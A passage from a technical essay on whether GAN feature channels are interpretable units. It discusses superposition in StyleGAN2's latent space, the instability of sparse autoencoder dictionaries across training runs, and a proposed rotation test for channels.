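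Each of StyleGAN2's 9,088 styles is a weighted sum of the 512 numbers in w, so each corresponds to a direction in W. These directions must overlap because W has only 512 dimensions. If many style channels have distinct meanings, W must hold those meanings in superposition. This would help explain how an attribute can have a clean channel in S but no clean direction in W, since a step in W that raises the right style also changes other styles whose directions overlap with that style's direction.

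It is less clear whether the feature maps themselves are in superposition. If they are, rare attributes should be the first to share channels. Wu and colleagues found no disentangled channel for ten attributes, but several of these are common, such as straight hair and a big nose. That fits correlated or compound attributes better than superposition. However, they had already excluded nine attributes for being too rare in the generated images, and those were the most likely to share channels. The many units that people could not name in Bau and colleagues' living-room generator are also inconclusive evidence, since they may mix several concepts or just be hard to describe.

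Superposition remains a hypothesis even for language models, where researchers have studied it most. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, point out that units can respond to several unrelated things even when there are enough units for every feature.

Elhage and colleagues also define a middle case, which they call partially basis-aligned, where every feature combines a few axes. StyleCLIP's edits, which initially use 20 channels for real faces, would fit this description if the underlying features are that sparse. But StyleCLIP's threshold forces its directions to be sparse, so their sparsity alone is not evidence that the features are.

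### Replacing the channels with a learned dictionary

If single channels mix several concepts, a learned set of directions might be better. In language models, the main tool for finding such a set is the sparse autoencoder. It learns a large dictionary of directions from examples and rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few of them. Many of these directions are easier to interpret than single neurons.

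The dictionary depends on how someone trains it. Barez and colleagues report that often fewer than half of the features stay the same when only the random seed changes. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the effect of the amount of data. They compared smaller training runs with a reference run on 500 million tokens (pieces of text) and counted a feature as recovered only if both its input and output directions had a cosine above 0.7 with the same reference feature. For one type of sparse autoencoder on the language model Gemma-2-2B, the results were:

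| Training tokens | Features with the same counterpart by both matchings | Features recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |

An older type did better, recovering 28% of its features at 5 million tokens and 47% at 50 million. In both cases, the smaller runs reconstructed the model's activations almost as well as the reference did, so good reconstruction is weak evidence that a dictionary contains the features the network uses. Ghosh and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Gerasimov and colleagues, in which the unstable features carried little information and fell within small groups of dimensions that did recur. Such a group may be real even when the choice of axes inside it is arbitrary, much like a chunk of BigGAN's z.

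Channels have the practical advantage of being fixed for a given generator, so two people who look for a smile channel search the same list. GANSpace's directions are also fixed, apart from sampling error, but a learned direction search can return a different set each time it runs.

### A rotation test for GANs

A literature search found no rotation test of a GAN's feature maps or style channels. The closest is Voynov and Babenko's comparison of coordinate and random directions, but it was done in Z. The DCI scores compare S with other spaces, not with a rotated version of S, so they aren't a rotation test either.

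For a Progressive GAN, the test could follow *Network Dissection* closely. A researcher would rotate the 512 channels of one layer, using the same rotation at every location, and match the new axes to objects. A rotated axis has no natural sign, so the researcher should count a match at either its high or low values. The researcher would then remove the 20 axes that best match trees by subtracting (q·r)q from the activations r for each axis q, and could compare the share of tree pixels that disappears with the 53.3% that Bau and colleagues removed with ordinary units. The later layers stay the same, so any difference comes from the choice of axes.

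For StyleGAN2, the counterpart of a single-channel edit would multiply the feature maps by

I + αqqᵀ

where q is a vector of length 1 over the layer's channels. This scales the pattern q by 1 + α and leaves every perpendicular pattern unchanged. When q is one of the original axes, it is an ordinary channel edit. When q = (1, 1)/√2 and α = 1, it is the matrix [[1.5, 0.5], [0.5, 1.5]] from the two-channel example. The matrix belongs in the convolution weights before demodulation, where the styles already act.

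The comparison would need three sets of axes: the original channels, several random rotations within each layer, and a rotation optimised to give the cleanest controls. Wu and colleagues' relevance score relies on a separate style for each channel, which rotated axes lack, so the researcher should choose candidates by their measured effect, as AttFind does. Each set needs the same number of candidates and edits of matched strength. Raters should not know which set an edit comes from, and the list of attributes should include the rare ones that earlier searches left out.

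If random rotations gave as many disentangled controls as the channels, the channels would be a convenient but arbitrary choice of axes. If they gave far fewer, the channels would separate attributes better than most other axes do. The optimised rotation would show how much a better choice of axes could improve on the channels, provided the researcher tests it on attributes and images not used in the optimisation.

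One could then look for the cause with a training experiment like Bird's. StyleGAN2 scales channels and applies its leaky ReLU along the same axes, so their effects are hard to separate. A modified generator could apply the styles along rotated axes, as Q diag(s) Qᵀ, and keep the leaky ReLU on the original ones. After training, attributes lining up with the columns of Q would suggest that the styles are the stronger influence, while attributes lining up with the original channels would suggest that the leaky ReLU is.
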